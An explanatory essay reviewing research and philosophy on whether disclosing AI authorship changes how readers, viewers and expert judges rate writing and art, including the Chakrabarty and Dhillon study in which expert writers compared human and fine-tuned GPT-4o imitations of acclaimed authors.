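People who know more about AI seem to react less harshly. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026), 261 people in Japan rated the supposed author of several texts, then rated the author again after being told that AI had written or edited some percentage of each text. The texts, all written by GPT-4o, included letters, news reports, passages from novels and a prose poem. Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, care, competence and likability generally fell, most sharply for social and personal writing. The drop was smaller among people who were better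 at using and recognising AI.

The same people answered the same questions before and after the disclosure, so some may have lowered their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it. They were also rating the author, not the text, so a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean they enjoyed the text less.

### Pictures and music

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) pooled 159 measurements of the effect of telling people that AI made a work, and sorted them by type of response.

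| Response to the picture | Studies | Measurements | Average effect of believing that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people perceive it | 6 | 16 | Small and negative |
| What they feel about it and how they value it | 27 | 94 | Small and negative |
| What they think it means | 26 | 49 | Moderate and negative |

Psychologists usually call an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations small and one of about 0.5 moderate. Suppose we pick one rating at random from people who think a human made a picture and another from people who think AI did. The first rating would be higher about 56% of the time with a small effect and about 64% of the time with a moderate one, so even a moderate effect leaves a lot of overlap between the two groups' ratings.

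Believing that AI made a picture seems to reduce the meaning viewers find in it more than its visual appeal. That makes sense, since people often interpret a picture by asking what the artist intended. The effect on perception is the most surprising, but it was small on average, and only six studies measured it. A press headline about the research still said that the bias changes how viewers see colour and brightness.

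The effects also varied more between studies than chance would explain. They depended on the participants' age, which de Rooij thinks may reflect a generational shift, and on the style of the art and where the images came from. De Rooij concludes that the bias probably isn't a fixed feature of how people respond to AI art. The persistent penalty in Raj, Berg and Seamans's experiments may be compatible with this conclusion, because they tested only writing and recruited from one platform. A penalty can keep the same direction across such experiments and still vary widely in size across audiences and art forms.

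Published averages can be too high if researchers tend not to publish studies that find no effect. Selective publication is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because the effect appeared consistently in 16 preregistered experiments on writing.

Haverals and Martin also cite research in which listeners found a composition less moving or less skilful when they believed a machine had composed it. But listeners respond to the performance as well as the composition. When a pianist plays a machine's piece, as Winifred Kerner did at the Oregon concert, the AI label applies only to the composition. With Suno, AI also produces the singing, so the label covers almost everything a listener hears. A single figure for how much the label changes ratings may therefore not apply to both kinds of music.

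### What people say and what they do

A lower rating doesn't necessarily change what someone reads or buys. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the same short story by ChatGPT. Half were told that the author Jason Brown had written it (Johnson, 2025, *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works*). Participants assessed the story and said how much they would pay and how much work they would do to finish reading it.

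People who thought AI had written the story rated it significantly worse. But they spent as long reading it as the other group, and were willing to pay as much money and do as much work to reach the end. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing over AI writing.

The AI label may change what people think they should say about a work more than it changes their experience of it. A reader might enjoy an AI story as much as anyone else but give it a low score to express disapproval of AI. If so, the drop in survey ratings would overstate how much the label reduces people's enjoyment.

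But people may want to finish a story for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Someone who has read half of a mediocre thriller may still pay to learn who the murderer is. Abel and Johnson's participants had already started the only story they were offered. The label might matter more before people start reading, when they are choosing between two books and know nothing else about them.

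The sample was also too small to rule out a slight difference. With about 327 people under each label, an experiment will often miss an effect smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations, the conventional size of a small effect. The study still gives good reason to doubt that the label greatly changes behaviour.

### Judges who supply their own label

Removing the labels doesn't fully solve the problem, because judges may still mark down works that they suspect are by AI.

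How much this distorts a comparison depends on how well judges can identify AI work. Suppose a judge takes *L* points off any work that she believes AI made. If *a* is the share of AI works that she suspects and *h* is the share of human works that she suspects, AI works lose an average of *aL* points and human works lose *hL*. The comparison between them shifts against AI by

*L*(*a* − *h*).

When a test has equal numbers of human and AI works, *a* − *h* is twice the judge's accuracy minus 1. A judge who is right half the time suspects both kinds of work equally often, so her suspicions favour neither on average, however strongly she dislikes AI. If she is right 90% of the time, the gap between her average ratings of human and AI work includes 80% of the full penalty, and her "blind" ratings are almost the same as labelled ones.

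The results from earlier tests give a rough idea of how large the distortion could be:

| Judges | Accuracy | Share of the label penalty that remains in a blind comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Porter and Machery's poetry readers | 46.6% | −7% |
| All participants in the AI Art Turing Test | 60.6% | 21% |
| Professional artists in the same test | 66% | 32% |
| An imaginary judge who is nearly always right | 95% | 90% |

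The poetry readers' figure is negative because they suspected the human poems of being AI-made slightly more often than ChatGPT's. Given that study's label effect of about 0.8 points, this difference in suspicion would have helped ChatGPT by only about 0.05 points, far too little to explain its lead of about one point.

These calculations assume that suspecting AI made a work lowers its rating as much as an explicit label does, and that the drop is the same for every work. Suspicion probably lowers ratings less than a label, since people are seldom certain of their guesses.

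Suspicion can be unfair to individual works even when it has no effect on the average comparison. In the AI Art Turing Test, 60% of people thought AI made Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer*, compared with an average of 37% for the human pictures. If everyone who suspected AI took off the same number of points, the Ingres would lose about 1.6 times as many points as the average human picture, for reasons unrelated to its quality. Suspicion also makes judges disagree more, because two people who like a picture equally will score it differently if only one of them thinks AI made it.

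The labelled experiments show that belief can affect ratings, because the researchers decided what each person was told. In blind tests, how much people like a work can also affect whether they believe a human made it. The Czech poetry study suggests that both happen. The difference in liking between stanzas readers thought were human and those they thought were AI was more than twice the difference between the poets' stanzas and the model's. In Sears and Weisberg's experiment, assigned labels made only half as much difference as the text. The two studies used different material, but it is hard to attribute such a large difference in the Czech study to the effect of belief alone.

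Sears and Weisberg also ran two follow-up experiments that fit this explanation. A total of 905 people each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and guessed who wrote each one. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. With more than 400 people in each experiment, 39% is too low to be chance. People would make this mistake if they preferred ChatGPT's story and assumed the better story was human, but it isn't clear why they would do so in only one of the experiments. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed more accurately, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction didn't.

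A small dislike could grow if it makes people suspect that AI made the work, and that suspicion makes them like it less. A reader who finds a paragraph clumsy may decide that AI wrote it, then read the rest less charitably. A human author with a weak first paragraph could lose points both for the paragraph and for being mistaken for a machine.

Researchers can reduce suspicion by not mentioning AI, as Haverals and Martin did with their unlabelled group and Farrell did at the Italian library. This will work less well as people come to expect AI writing everywhere. Researchers can also ask each judge afterwards who they thought made the work, though the answer may be influenced by whether the judge liked it.

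Researchers can also compare the works with a crossed design, in which equal numbers of people see each work under each label. The label effect then cancels out in the average ratings. The 0.42-point lead for ChatGPT's stories is an average of this kind, so it may be a fairer comparison than a blind test whose judges are all guessing who wrote each story. But the method depends on people believing the labels. Someone who recognises ChatGPT's style won't believe a label saying a human wrote the story, and will probably mark it down anyway.

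## Is it a mistake to care who made a work?

Readers give the same story a lower score when they believe that AI wrote it. This is a bias only if who wrote the story is irrelevant to what they are judging. A teacher who lowers a mark after learning that the student copied the essay isn't biased, because the mark is for the student's own work. But it is bias if learning the student's name makes the teacher see more spelling mistakes, since the name doesn't change the spelling. Philosophers, writing mostly about forgeries, disagree about how far judging art resembles each case.

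### The case for ignoring the maker

The critic Clive Bell argued in *Art* (1914) that what matters in a picture is "significant form", an arrangement of lines and colours that moves the viewer. He thought viewers needed a sense of form, colour and space, but didn't need to know who made the picture or when. In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), W.K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley made a similar argument about poems. They said that critics usually can't find out what a poet intended, and shouldn't judge the poem's success by it anyway. They compared judging a poem to judging a pudding, which only has to work. If the poet succeeded, they argued, the poem itself shows what she was trying to do.

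Forgery is the standard test of this view. Dutton describes in *Artistic Crimes* how Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter who resented the critics for ignoring him, forged a Vermeer. When a Rotterdam museum unveiled it in 1937, a leading authority called it "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft". Van Meegeren confessed only after the war, when he was on trial for selling a national treasure to Hermann Göring. His confession did not change the painting itself, and the writer Arthur Koestler concluded from such cases that a work's origin is irrelevant to its aesthetic qualities. He thought anyone who prefers a poor original to a better forgery is confused or a snob.

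Experiments with swapped labels create the situation that this argument needs. If Koestler is right, the whole label effect is a mistake.

The argument also works fairly well for machine-made poems. Wimsatt and Beardsley attributed the thoughts in a poem to a speaker within it, not to the poet. So the line "I buried my father in March" is no more dishonest in a machine's poem than in one by a poet whose father is alive. The argument is much weaker for a memoir, because readers take that sentence as a report of a real event.

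### Kant's nightingale

In section 42 of *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant describes a country host who hides a boy in the bushes on a summer evening to imitate a nightingale with a reed. The imitation is perfect, and the guests are delighted because they think they are hearing a real bird. But Kant says that once people discover such a trick, "no one will long endure listening to this song".

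Kant separates judging that something is beautiful from taking an interest in its existence. In his view, people judge beauty by form alone, but they also take pleasure in the fact that nature produced something beautiful. Listeners lose that second pleasure when they learn that the nightingale they were enjoying is a boy imitating one. Similarly, a nature lover who finds that some flowers are artificial loses interest in them at once, though he might still use them to decorate a room. Kant's distinction suggests that the song should remain beautiful even if nobody cares to hear it. But he also writes that after the discovery even taste finds nothing beautiful in it, which is hard to reconcile with that distinction.

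The story is not a close precedent for disappointment with AI art. The guests thought they were hearing nature but were hearing a person, whereas a reader who learns that ChatGPT wrote a poem had assumed that a person wrote it. Kant also thought that art never arouses the immediate interest that natural beauty does, so the reader has no such interest to lose.

Kant's next section is more relevant, because it reserves the word "art" for "production through freedom", meaning deliberate acts guided by reason. To Kant, a honeycomb is art only by analogy, because bees don't deliberate. If language models don't deliberate in his sense either, their poems aren't art by his definition. But Kant thought that flowers and birdsong were beautiful without being art, so a judge who followed him could deny that a machine's poem was art and still rate its form as highly as before.

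### Learning to see the difference

In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman imagined a viewer who can't see any difference between an original and a forgery. He argued that it still matters to her which is which. Because she knows that the two differ, she knows she might learn to see a difference, so she looks at them differently.

Van Meegeren's career supports this. Following Goodman's suggestions, Dutton thinks the first forgery was a plausible Vermeer, though its faces already had features of van Meegeren's own style. Later forgeries had more of these features, but experts compared them with earlier forgeries they believed were genuine. Now that experts no longer count the forgeries as Vermeers, Dutton finds some of the later ones so bad he wonders how anyone was fooled.

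A true label can also help a reader notice that a machine-written poem follows a formula. Davis knew which poems were ChatGPT's when he found his rule about stanzas and rhyme.

However, this is a reason to reread the poem, not to mark it down beforehand. It also can't explain the whole label effect, because readers mark down human stories falsely labeled as AI-written, and those stories have no machine-made faults to notice.

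### Judging a work as the right kind of thing

Kendall Walton's "Categories of Art" (1970) gives a more precise account of how a work's origin could matter. Walton imagines a society that has no paintings but has an art form called guernicas. These are reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, some with rolling surfaces and others jagged (quoted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression*, 2020). People in this society would see Picasso's painting as a perfectly flat guernica, and they might find it cold or lifeless, while we find it violent and dynamic.

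This is because some features are standard for a category and others vary within it. We ignore the flatness of *Guernica* because all paintings are flat, and we respond to its figures instead. People in the imaginary society would ignore the figures, which all guernicas share, and respond to the flatness.

Savčić (2025), in *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects*, sets out Walton's four considerations for deciding which category is correct for a work. Two are that the work has many of the category's standard features and that it seems better when people see it as belonging to that category. The other two concern whether the artist intended the work for that category and whether the artist's society recognised the category. Walton argued that without these last two, which are about the work's origin, a critic could turn a clichéd work into a masterpiece by inventing a category in which clichés are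 daring.

Savčić applies this to AICAN, the system that Ahmed Elgammal's team trained to avoid established styles. She argues that its pictures belong to no recognised category and have no artist's intention behind them, so there is no correct way to see them. She would call them aesthetic objects, like attractive things in nature, rather than artworks.

Her argument covers only pictures that no human artist has modified, and it wouldn't apply to most of the poems in these experiments. The sonnet is a centuries-old form, and someone who asks ChatGPT for one wants people to read the result as a sonnet. On Walton's account, it seems right to judge it as one, and that gives no reason to mark it down.

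Another reason Walton's account is an unlikely defence of the label effect is that he counts only categories people can recognise by looking or listening. "Things that look like etchings" counts, but "etchings" doesn't, because another process could produce the same look. By this rule "made by AI" doesn't count either, although "verse in ChatGPT's usual style" might.

Knowing a work's correct category is also not enough to see the work in that category. Madeleine Ransom emphasises this in the symposium that Cavedon-Taylor introduces in *"Categories of Art" at 50*. In Walton's view, people learn to see works in a category mainly by seeing many examples. Someone who has read hardly any AI poetry can't learn this from a label above a poem.

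Nick Zangwill doubts that category matters as much as Walton thinks. He argues, as Savčić describes it, that calling the flat guernica lifeless may only mean that it is less lively than most guernicas, and that it could still be exactly as lively as Picasso's painting. Savčić finds this counterintuitive, but judges may well use rating scales this way. Two judges who agree completely about an AI poem might still score it differently, if one gives it 7 out of 10 because it is good for a machine and the other gives it 5 because she is comparing it with Keats.

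### Art as achievement

Dutton thinks that origin matters because a work of art is something a person achieved. In his example, Smith is thrilled by a recording of Liszt's piano studies until Jones tells him that engineers sped it up. The recording sounds the same, but Smith is disappointed. Dutton thinks the disappointment is justified, because Smith was admiring the pianist for a speed that the engineers had produced.

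Dutton extends this to all the arts. Schubert's song "Erlkönig" is pleasant to hear, as driftwood is pleasant to look at, but it is also Schubert's solution to the problem of setting a poem with three voices for one singer and a piano. On this account, the main thing wrong with a forgery is that it misrepresents an achievement. Attributing a work to the wrong person may matter much less. If some decent stanzas by Keats turned out to be by Shelley, our view of the achievement might hardly change.

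Dutton also discusses a case from the philosopher John Dewey, in which an object someone enjoyed as a primitive carving turns out to be natural. He says that it could still be "angular" or "jagged", but no longer "economical" or "witty". This suggests a way to check the words on a rating scale. If a word would still apply to an object that nobody had made, learning who made a work shouldn't change its rating for that word.

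Unlike driftwood, a machine's poem depends on human work. People built the model and wrote the texts it learned from, and usually someone asked for the poem. So an AI label may shift the achievement to other people rather than remove it. Dutton allows that Smith might come to admire the engineer.

Readers may still think less of work that took a machine two seconds. Commenting on Dutton's paper, Walton said that even the Grand Canyon would hardly be an achievement for an all-powerful God, because making it would be "too easy to be impressive". But learning that a machine made a work can also make the achievement seem greater. The Oregon audience that took EMI's piece for real Bach might reasonably have been more impressed to learn that a program had composed it, since few programs could do anything like that in 1997.

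Dutton goes further and claims that origins are part of the concept of art, so anyone who ignores them has misunderstood what art is. Even if he is right, people can ask other questions about a poem, such as whether it would sound good at a wedding. He accepts that people can admire a work without enjoying it. They should also be able to enjoy a poem without admiring whoever or whatever wrote it.

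### Why ratings fall

These arguments show what judges could reasonably care about, but not what actually lowers their ratings. Psychologists have studied that directly.

Newman and Bloom (2012), in *Art and authenticity*, asked why people value original artworks more than identical duplicates. In five experiments, they described cases where someone duplicated an object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture. They found support for two explanations: people value the original as a unique creative act, as Dutton would expect, and they value the artist's physical contact with it. In related research, one participant said a copy lacked the "heart and soul" that the artist had put into the original. According to Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions*, Newman stressed that such findings show how people think about originals, not what makes originals valuable.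 *The Vanity of Small Differences*, a philosophical reply, argues that caring about physical contact isn't clearly irrational in judgments of art.

Physical contact can't explain much about why people care who wrote a poem they read on a screen, since no author has touched it, and an AI poem isn't a duplicate of a human one. Experiments in *The Mind in the Object* are more relevant because they varied whether a person or software was the source of an object's symbolic content. The source affected how much people valued symbolic objects, but not functional or purely aesthetic ones. The researchers concluded that neither touch nor creative performance could explain this. People may simply care whether a message comes from a person.

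Beliefs about creativity also affect how people judge art. In *Defending humankind* (2023), Millet, Buehler and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,708 people. Participants thought the same artwork was less creative when it was labelled as AI-made, and so felt less awe. The effect was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. Millet and colleagues think these people mark down AI art to protect that belief. But if creativity depends partly on how a work is made, people who think machines lack it are being consistent when they give AI art a low creativity score. Even if they are wrong about machines, they may not have misjudged the picture.

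Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, describe a similar mismatch. People think that making art requires feelings and the ability to plan and act, and that AI has less of both than humans do. In their own experiment, participants appreciated the same pictures less when they were labeled as AI-made.

*Will people embrace AI art* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several other explanations on Chinese students without art training. AI generated all the pictures, including those labelled as human-made.

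To test the effect of effort, they invented a model called SuperPainter, which had supposedly cost 500 million yuan and took 30 to 40 minutes to make a picture. Students thought it put in more effort than ordinary AI but less than a human artist, and their ratings of the pictures' creativity, beauty and delicacy followed the same order. But the students didn't like SuperPainter's pictures significantly more than ordinary AI's. The expensive model may also have seemed more capable, so effort isn't the only possible explanation for its higher ratings.

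In another experiment, the researchers told some students that an illustration company might buy an AI model to help its artists, and told others that the model might replace the artists. The second group chose AI-labelled pictures less often. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a sense of threat. But the students thought they were helping to evaluate the model, so some may have been trying to save the artists' jobs. That may be a good reason to vote against the AI pictures, but it is unrelated to how beautiful they are.

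The students also said they paid more attention to the emotions in pictures labelled as human. The researchers found this pattern in an unplanned analysis, after their instructions had failed to direct the students' attention. If it is real, some of the label effect may come from viewers overlooking things they would have found under a different label. Dutton's argument wouldn't justify overlooking them, because a viewer has to look properly at a picture to know what anyone achieved in it.

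### What a label can properly change

So whether a changed rating is a mistake depends on the question being asked. The table gives the most defensible answers for a work that stays the same.

| What the judge rates | Can learning who made it properly change the rating? |
|---|---|
| Brightness, rhythm, grammar | No, except by prompting the judge to notice something that is really there |
| Liveliness, unity | Disputed: Walton allows it if the correct category changes, while Zangwill would often deny it |
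| Skill, originality, achievement | Yes, in either direction |
| Sincerity, or what the maker meant | Yes |
| The judge's own enjoyment | Yes, because the judge is reporting a feeling |
| Worth as a possession | Yes, if buyers care about the maker |

De Rooij's pooled results fit this fairly well. The average effect was largest for the meaning people found in pictures, the judgment to which the maker is most relevant. The fall in empathy for ChatGPT's invented personal stories is also easy to defend.

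The small effect on perception is harder to excuse. If people rate the same picture as less colourful because of a label, at least some of them are wrong about the colours. It is less clear that the effect on emotion is a mistake. A viewer who says a picture moved her less may be telling the truth, even if the only cause was her dislike of AI companies.

Some rating words also have two meanings. Zhang's students scored paintings lower for delicacy, which the researchers defined as how refined a painting was, when the paintings were labelled as AI. A separate group who saw the pictures without labels found no significant difference between the two sets. The label misled the students if they were judging fineness of detail, but it gave them a reason to answer differently if they were judging the care that the painter had taken.

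Caring who made a work is more clearly a mistake in tasks where the maker shouldn't matter. Haverals and Martin asked which passage better matched an intended style, and swapping the authorship labels changed people's choices. The AI judges also favoured passages labelled simply "Human-authored", which has no bearing on whether a passage sounds like Cockney. Deferring to Queneau is easier to defend, since he devised the exercises and his version might define the style. The penalty that Raj, Berg and Seamans found when readers judged coherence and logic also looks like an error.

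People don't seem to apply the penalty to everything. Zhang and colleagues also had 102 students rate uses for new materials, such as preserving flowers in resin. The label made no significant difference to how novel or useful the ideas seemed. The evidence for no effect was moderate for usefulness but weak for novelty, where the data were less than twice as likely with no effect as with one. Because the students rated short practical ideas rather than pictures, the result doesn't show that asking for objective judgments would remove the effect from art.

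### What a rating instruction has to specify

The question "Which poem is better?" is too vague for a label effect to count as an error. Some judges will compare the words and others will compare what the authors achieved. If the second group rates a poem lower because it is labelled as AI-made, a researcher who wanted a judgment of the words will see prejudice, even though the judges answered reasonably.

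The instruction has to tell judges whether to rate the work or the act of making it. It should name the quality they are rating and the works to compare it with, so that nobody gives a high rating that means "good for a machine". It also has to say whether they may use what they know about the maker. If the instruction is "Rate how regular the rhythm is, compared with published poems in the same form, whoever wrote them", and randomly assigned "human" and "AI" labels change the average rating, the change is an error. If the instruction asks how much judges admire what the author did, a lower rating for work labelled "AI" can be reasonable, even when the researcher has misled them with a false label.

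Questions about enjoyment should specify whose enjoyment the rating is meant to predict. A reader who enjoys a poem less because she thinks AI wrote it is not mistaken about her own feelings. But if a publisher prints the poem without naming its author, her rating will underestimate how much readers enjoy it. If the publisher has to disclose that AI wrote the poem, her rating is a better guide than one from a blind evaluation.

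## Do trained judges do better than general readers?

Researchers who want good judgments of writing often hire people who write or teach writing, assuming they notice more than general readers do. These expert judges do agree with one another much more, but it is harder to show that they are right more often.

### Fourteen questions about a story

*Art or Artifice?* (2023), by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, was an early attempt to give experts a firmer basis for judging stories than a general impression. Eight people who write or teach creative writing suggested 126 ways to measure a story's creativity, and the researchers merged these into 14 yes-or-no questions, including whether the ending feels earned and whether the story has a subtext.

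The researchers then took 12 stories from the New Yorker, reduced each plot to a sentence, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a story of about the same length from that sentence. Ten other experts, including lecturers and literary agents, answered the questions without knowing who wrote each story. Three experts judged each one. The New Yorker stories passed 84.7% of the tests, Claude's 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and GPT-3.5's 8.7%.

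The experts' kappa averaged 0.41 across the questions. Their total scores for each story correlated at 0.69, which the paper calls strong agreement. But the gap in scores between the New Yorker stories and the models' stories was so large that it could have produced most of this agreement. If two experts agreed only on the average score for each of the four sources, and their totals otherwise varied at random by about 2.7 points out of 14, their totals would still correlate at 0.69. Agreement was also highest on questions where the gap was very wide, such as subtext (kappa 0.66), and lowest on questions where the models came closer to the New Yorker, such as coherence (0.27). So these experts could reliably tell a New Yorker story from a 2023 model's story, but they might have agreed much less about which of two New Yorker stories was better.

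Trained readers don't always rank human writing above machine writing. In Asano and Bastos's study, judges with literary backgrounds ranked the human endings of Japanese stories about as high as GPT-4's. The human writers in that study included amateurs, who are easier to match than the New Yorker's contributors.

### Imitating fifty authors

Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon later showed the same texts to experts and general readers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the results with 131 general readers, and *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* reports them with 516. Both papers use the same 28 experts, so the second isn't an independent replication of the first paper's findings about experts.

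The experts were young writers based in America, nearly all from graduate programmes such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. They also wrote the human excerpts used in the comparison. With help from five doctoral students in English, the researchers picked 50 acclaimed authors, including Annie Ernaux, Marilynne Robinson and Junot Díaz. For each author, they prepared a brief containing 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a summary of one more passage. The writers used the brief to write the summarised passage as the author might have written it, in up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author. They had no time limit and were paid $75 an excerpt.

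GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro then wrote excerpts from the same briefs. The researchers paired each of the 150 human excerpts with one by a model.

For the second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the books of 30 living authors. They bought the e-books, cut them into short passages, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. They then trained the model to turn each description back into the author's own words, leaving out the passage it would later have to imitate. Each of the 30 models wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with each of the three human versions to make 90 pairs. GPT-4o also corrected the grammar and any awkward or illogical constructions in the fine-tuned excerpts, so the judges saw lightly edited text.

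Judges saw each pair in random order, with nothing to show who wrote each excerpt. For quality, they chose the better-written excerpt. For style, they also saw the author's real passage and chose the closer imitation. Three experts judged each pair, and no expert judged their own work.

When the models had only the brief, a majority of the experts judging each pair preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs. After fine-tuning, a majority preferred the AI excerpt in 62.2% of pairs.

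General readers had never favoured the human writers, so fine-tuning didn't reverse their preference. In the smaller group, where five readers judged each pair, the AI excerpt won 56.0% of pairs before fine-tuning and 68.9% after. Chakrabarty and Dhillon say in their abstract that these readers consistently preferred AI, but the earlier result, 56.0% of 150 pairs, is too close to half to rule out a tie. The larger group showed a small but reliable preference for the prompted models.

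### Reading the odds ratios

The preprint with 516 readers gives its results as odds ratios. In a choice between two excerpts, every pick for one is a pick against the other, so the ratio grows quickly. If *p* is the share of choices that go to the AI, the odds ratio is

(*p* / (1 − *p*))<sup>2</sup>.

Working backwards gives the share of individual choices that went to the AI, with the odds ratios in brackets:

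| Question | Judges | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better written | Experts | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| Better written | General readers | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |
| Closer in style | Experts | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| Closer in style | General readers | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |

The preprint describes the experts' original preference for human writing as six- to eight-fold, but they chose the human excerpt a little under three times as often as the AI one. The 82.7% figure is higher than the 73% in the table because it is based on majority votes, which exaggerate a panel's preference.

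The experts slightly preferred fine-tuned AI on quality. The preprint's margin of error runs from about 52% to 63%, which may be too narrow because all 90 pairs drew on only 30 AI excerpts.

The two columns also cover different models. Before fine-tuning, Claude did best with the experts and GPT-4o did best with general readers. With the experts, GPT-4o won only 12% of its pairs before fine-tuning and about five times that share after. With general readers, Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant change in GPT-4o's results, so some of the rise from 57% to 70% may have come from dropping Claude and Gemini rather than from fine-tuning.

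All three models are long out of date, so the experts' preference for human writing is weak evidence of how they would judge a current model given the same brief. Fine-tuning reversed that preference without a newer model, which suggests that the experts did not prefer human writing to everything a machine could write.

### How much each group agreed

Kappa shows the clearest difference between the two groups.

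| Kappa | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on quality | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| General readers on quality | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Experts on style | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| General readers on style | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Chakrabarty and Dhillon conclude from these figures that it is important to recruit experts for complex, subjective tasks. That is true if a study has only a few judges, but averaging over many judges makes up for low agreement, as it did with the ratings of abstract paintings. If we treat kappa as the correlation between two judges, the average verdict of three experts on the prompted excerpts has a reliability of about 0.68. It would take about 24 general readers to match that, and the preprint used 19 for each of those pairs.

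So a researcher can get a consistent judgment of quality from either group, but the two groups' judgments would differ, as they did between Narayanan's two panels. Low agreement among judges is a reason to hire more of them, but not a reason to choose one group over the other.

Researchers can also raise agreement by training judges and dropping hard cases. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes a set of writing comparisons for which 11 professional evaluators spent eight hours learning to apply a rubric. A pair stayed in the set only if at least two of three evaluators agreed on the winner and the scores were far enough apart. This filtering makes sense for testing AI judges on clear cases, but it means that agreement within the set can't show how often professionals agree about writing in general.

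### What each group rewarded

Every judge had to explain each choice in a few sentences. General readers mostly praised writing that flowed well or was easier to follow. They often called a passage moving or beautiful without saying why. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for very long sentences.

Experts wrote more than general readers, averaging 126 words to their 79, and quoted the text more often. The experts discussed the narrator's point of view, what the characters left unsaid, and whether an image fitted the theme. For one pair of excerpts, an expert praised the "much more idiosyncratic narrative voice" of one. A general reader had to read that excerpt twice and preferred the other for its simple language.

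This looks like processing fluency, the ease of reading that may also have helped ChatGPT's poems. But general readers who rewarded flow were following the instructions. Judges had to choose the better-written text by considering coherence, defined as how well ideas flow together, fluency, defined as natural and smooth writing, and effectiveness. The experts who rewarded ambiguity or an odd voice were relying partly on standards they had brought with them.

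Those standards may well be better for judging literature, but some of the gap between experts and general readers may come from how each group understood the question rather than how much each noticed in the excerpts. A study could test this by asking separately which excerpt is easier to read and which is more worth rereading. If the two groups agreed on both, the gap would reflect only a difference in what they value.

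### Whether the experts are right

Some of the writers suspected that similar training had given them similar tastes. One said that most students on such programmes arrive having read the same books. Another compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" to the effect of the programmes on their students. The same 28 people wrote all the human excerpts, so when they preferred those excerpts, it may have been partly because they had all learned to write that kind of prose.

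The best evidence for the experts is that they often gave the same reasons independently. One pair of passages imitated a scene by Ernaux in which a working-class girl and her father eat in an expensive restaurant. Two experts separately objected that one version kept explaining the girl's discomfort. Both preferred the other and pointed to the line in which she admits she didn't know what yogurt was. In another pair, two experts singled out the same awkward comparison to uncooked spaghetti. Like the tasters in Hume's story who detected the key, these readers were responding to something that was really there. But it may not have been a fault, since a general reader might find the same explanations helpful.

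The question about style comes closest to having a right answer, because the judges could check each imitation against the original. A model trained on an author's books ought to imitate that author better than one given 20 samples. After fine-tuning, experts' choices shifted towards the AI by 45 percentage points on style and 31 points on quality. General readers' choices also shifted towards the AI, by 29 points on style, so both groups seem to have noticed a real improvement. Before fine-tuning, however, only the experts had a clear preference between the human and AI imitations.

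Agreement between experts is weak evidence that human writing is better, because they agreed more often when they slightly preferred AI writing. Two experts judging quality picked the same winner in about 77% of pairs when they mostly preferred the human excerpts, and in about 84% when they slightly preferred the AI ones. If agreement showed that they were right, their preference for the AI excerpts would deserve more trust than their preference for the human ones. But the higher figure may only mean that one excerpt was clearly better in more of the second set of pairs.

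The results before and after fine-tuning are compatible because the judges were reading different AI texts. Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-made but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts were much less likely to choose an excerpt with a high detection score, while the score made little difference to general readers' choices. This partly restates the main result, since nearly all the human excerpts scored close to zero. It also doesn't show whether the experts were marking down bad writing or writing that seemed to be by a machine.

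Clichés explain part of the link between detection scores and experts' choices. The researchers had Claude list possible clichés in each excerpt, and two of the researchers decided which ones counted. The number of clichés relative to an excerpt's length explained 16.4% of the link before fine-tuning and 1.3% afterwards, which is indistinguishable from zero. Few people would call disliking a cliché prejudice, so this part of the preference looks like sound judgment. Clichés and two other measured features of style explained about a quarter of the link. The rest could come from faults that nobody measured or from suspicion.

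The judges could have suspected that some excerpts were by AI. Nobody told them that any particular excerpt was, but the researchers had trouble recruiting writers because of the researchers' own links with AI, so those who took part probably knew of these links. Experts' verdicts on quality and style were also more strongly correlated before fine-tuning (0.64) than after it (0.39). In their preprint, the researchers suggest that signs of AI had lowered both scores, and that experts could judge quality and style separately once those signs had gone.

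A cleaner test would add clichés to some human excerpts and remove them from some AI ones. If experts marked down the altered human excerpts as heavily as the original AI ones, they would be judging the writing. If they still disliked the edited AI excerpts, they would be responding to something other than the clichés.

### After the writers found out

A few weeks after the judging ended, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the 28 writers for about an hour each. Before the interviews, he and Dhillon sent each writer 15 pairs of excerpts with the judges' reasons. In ten of the pairs, another expert had preferred an AI excerpt to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had chosen an AI excerpt over a colleague's.

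Many of the writers were shaken. One was "pretty horrified" and had expected to be better at recognising AI. A writer who had been pleased with their imitation of Roxane Gay began to doubt their command of language. Another searched their own work for something a machine couldn't mimic, and asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" One planned to start running students' work through AI detectors.

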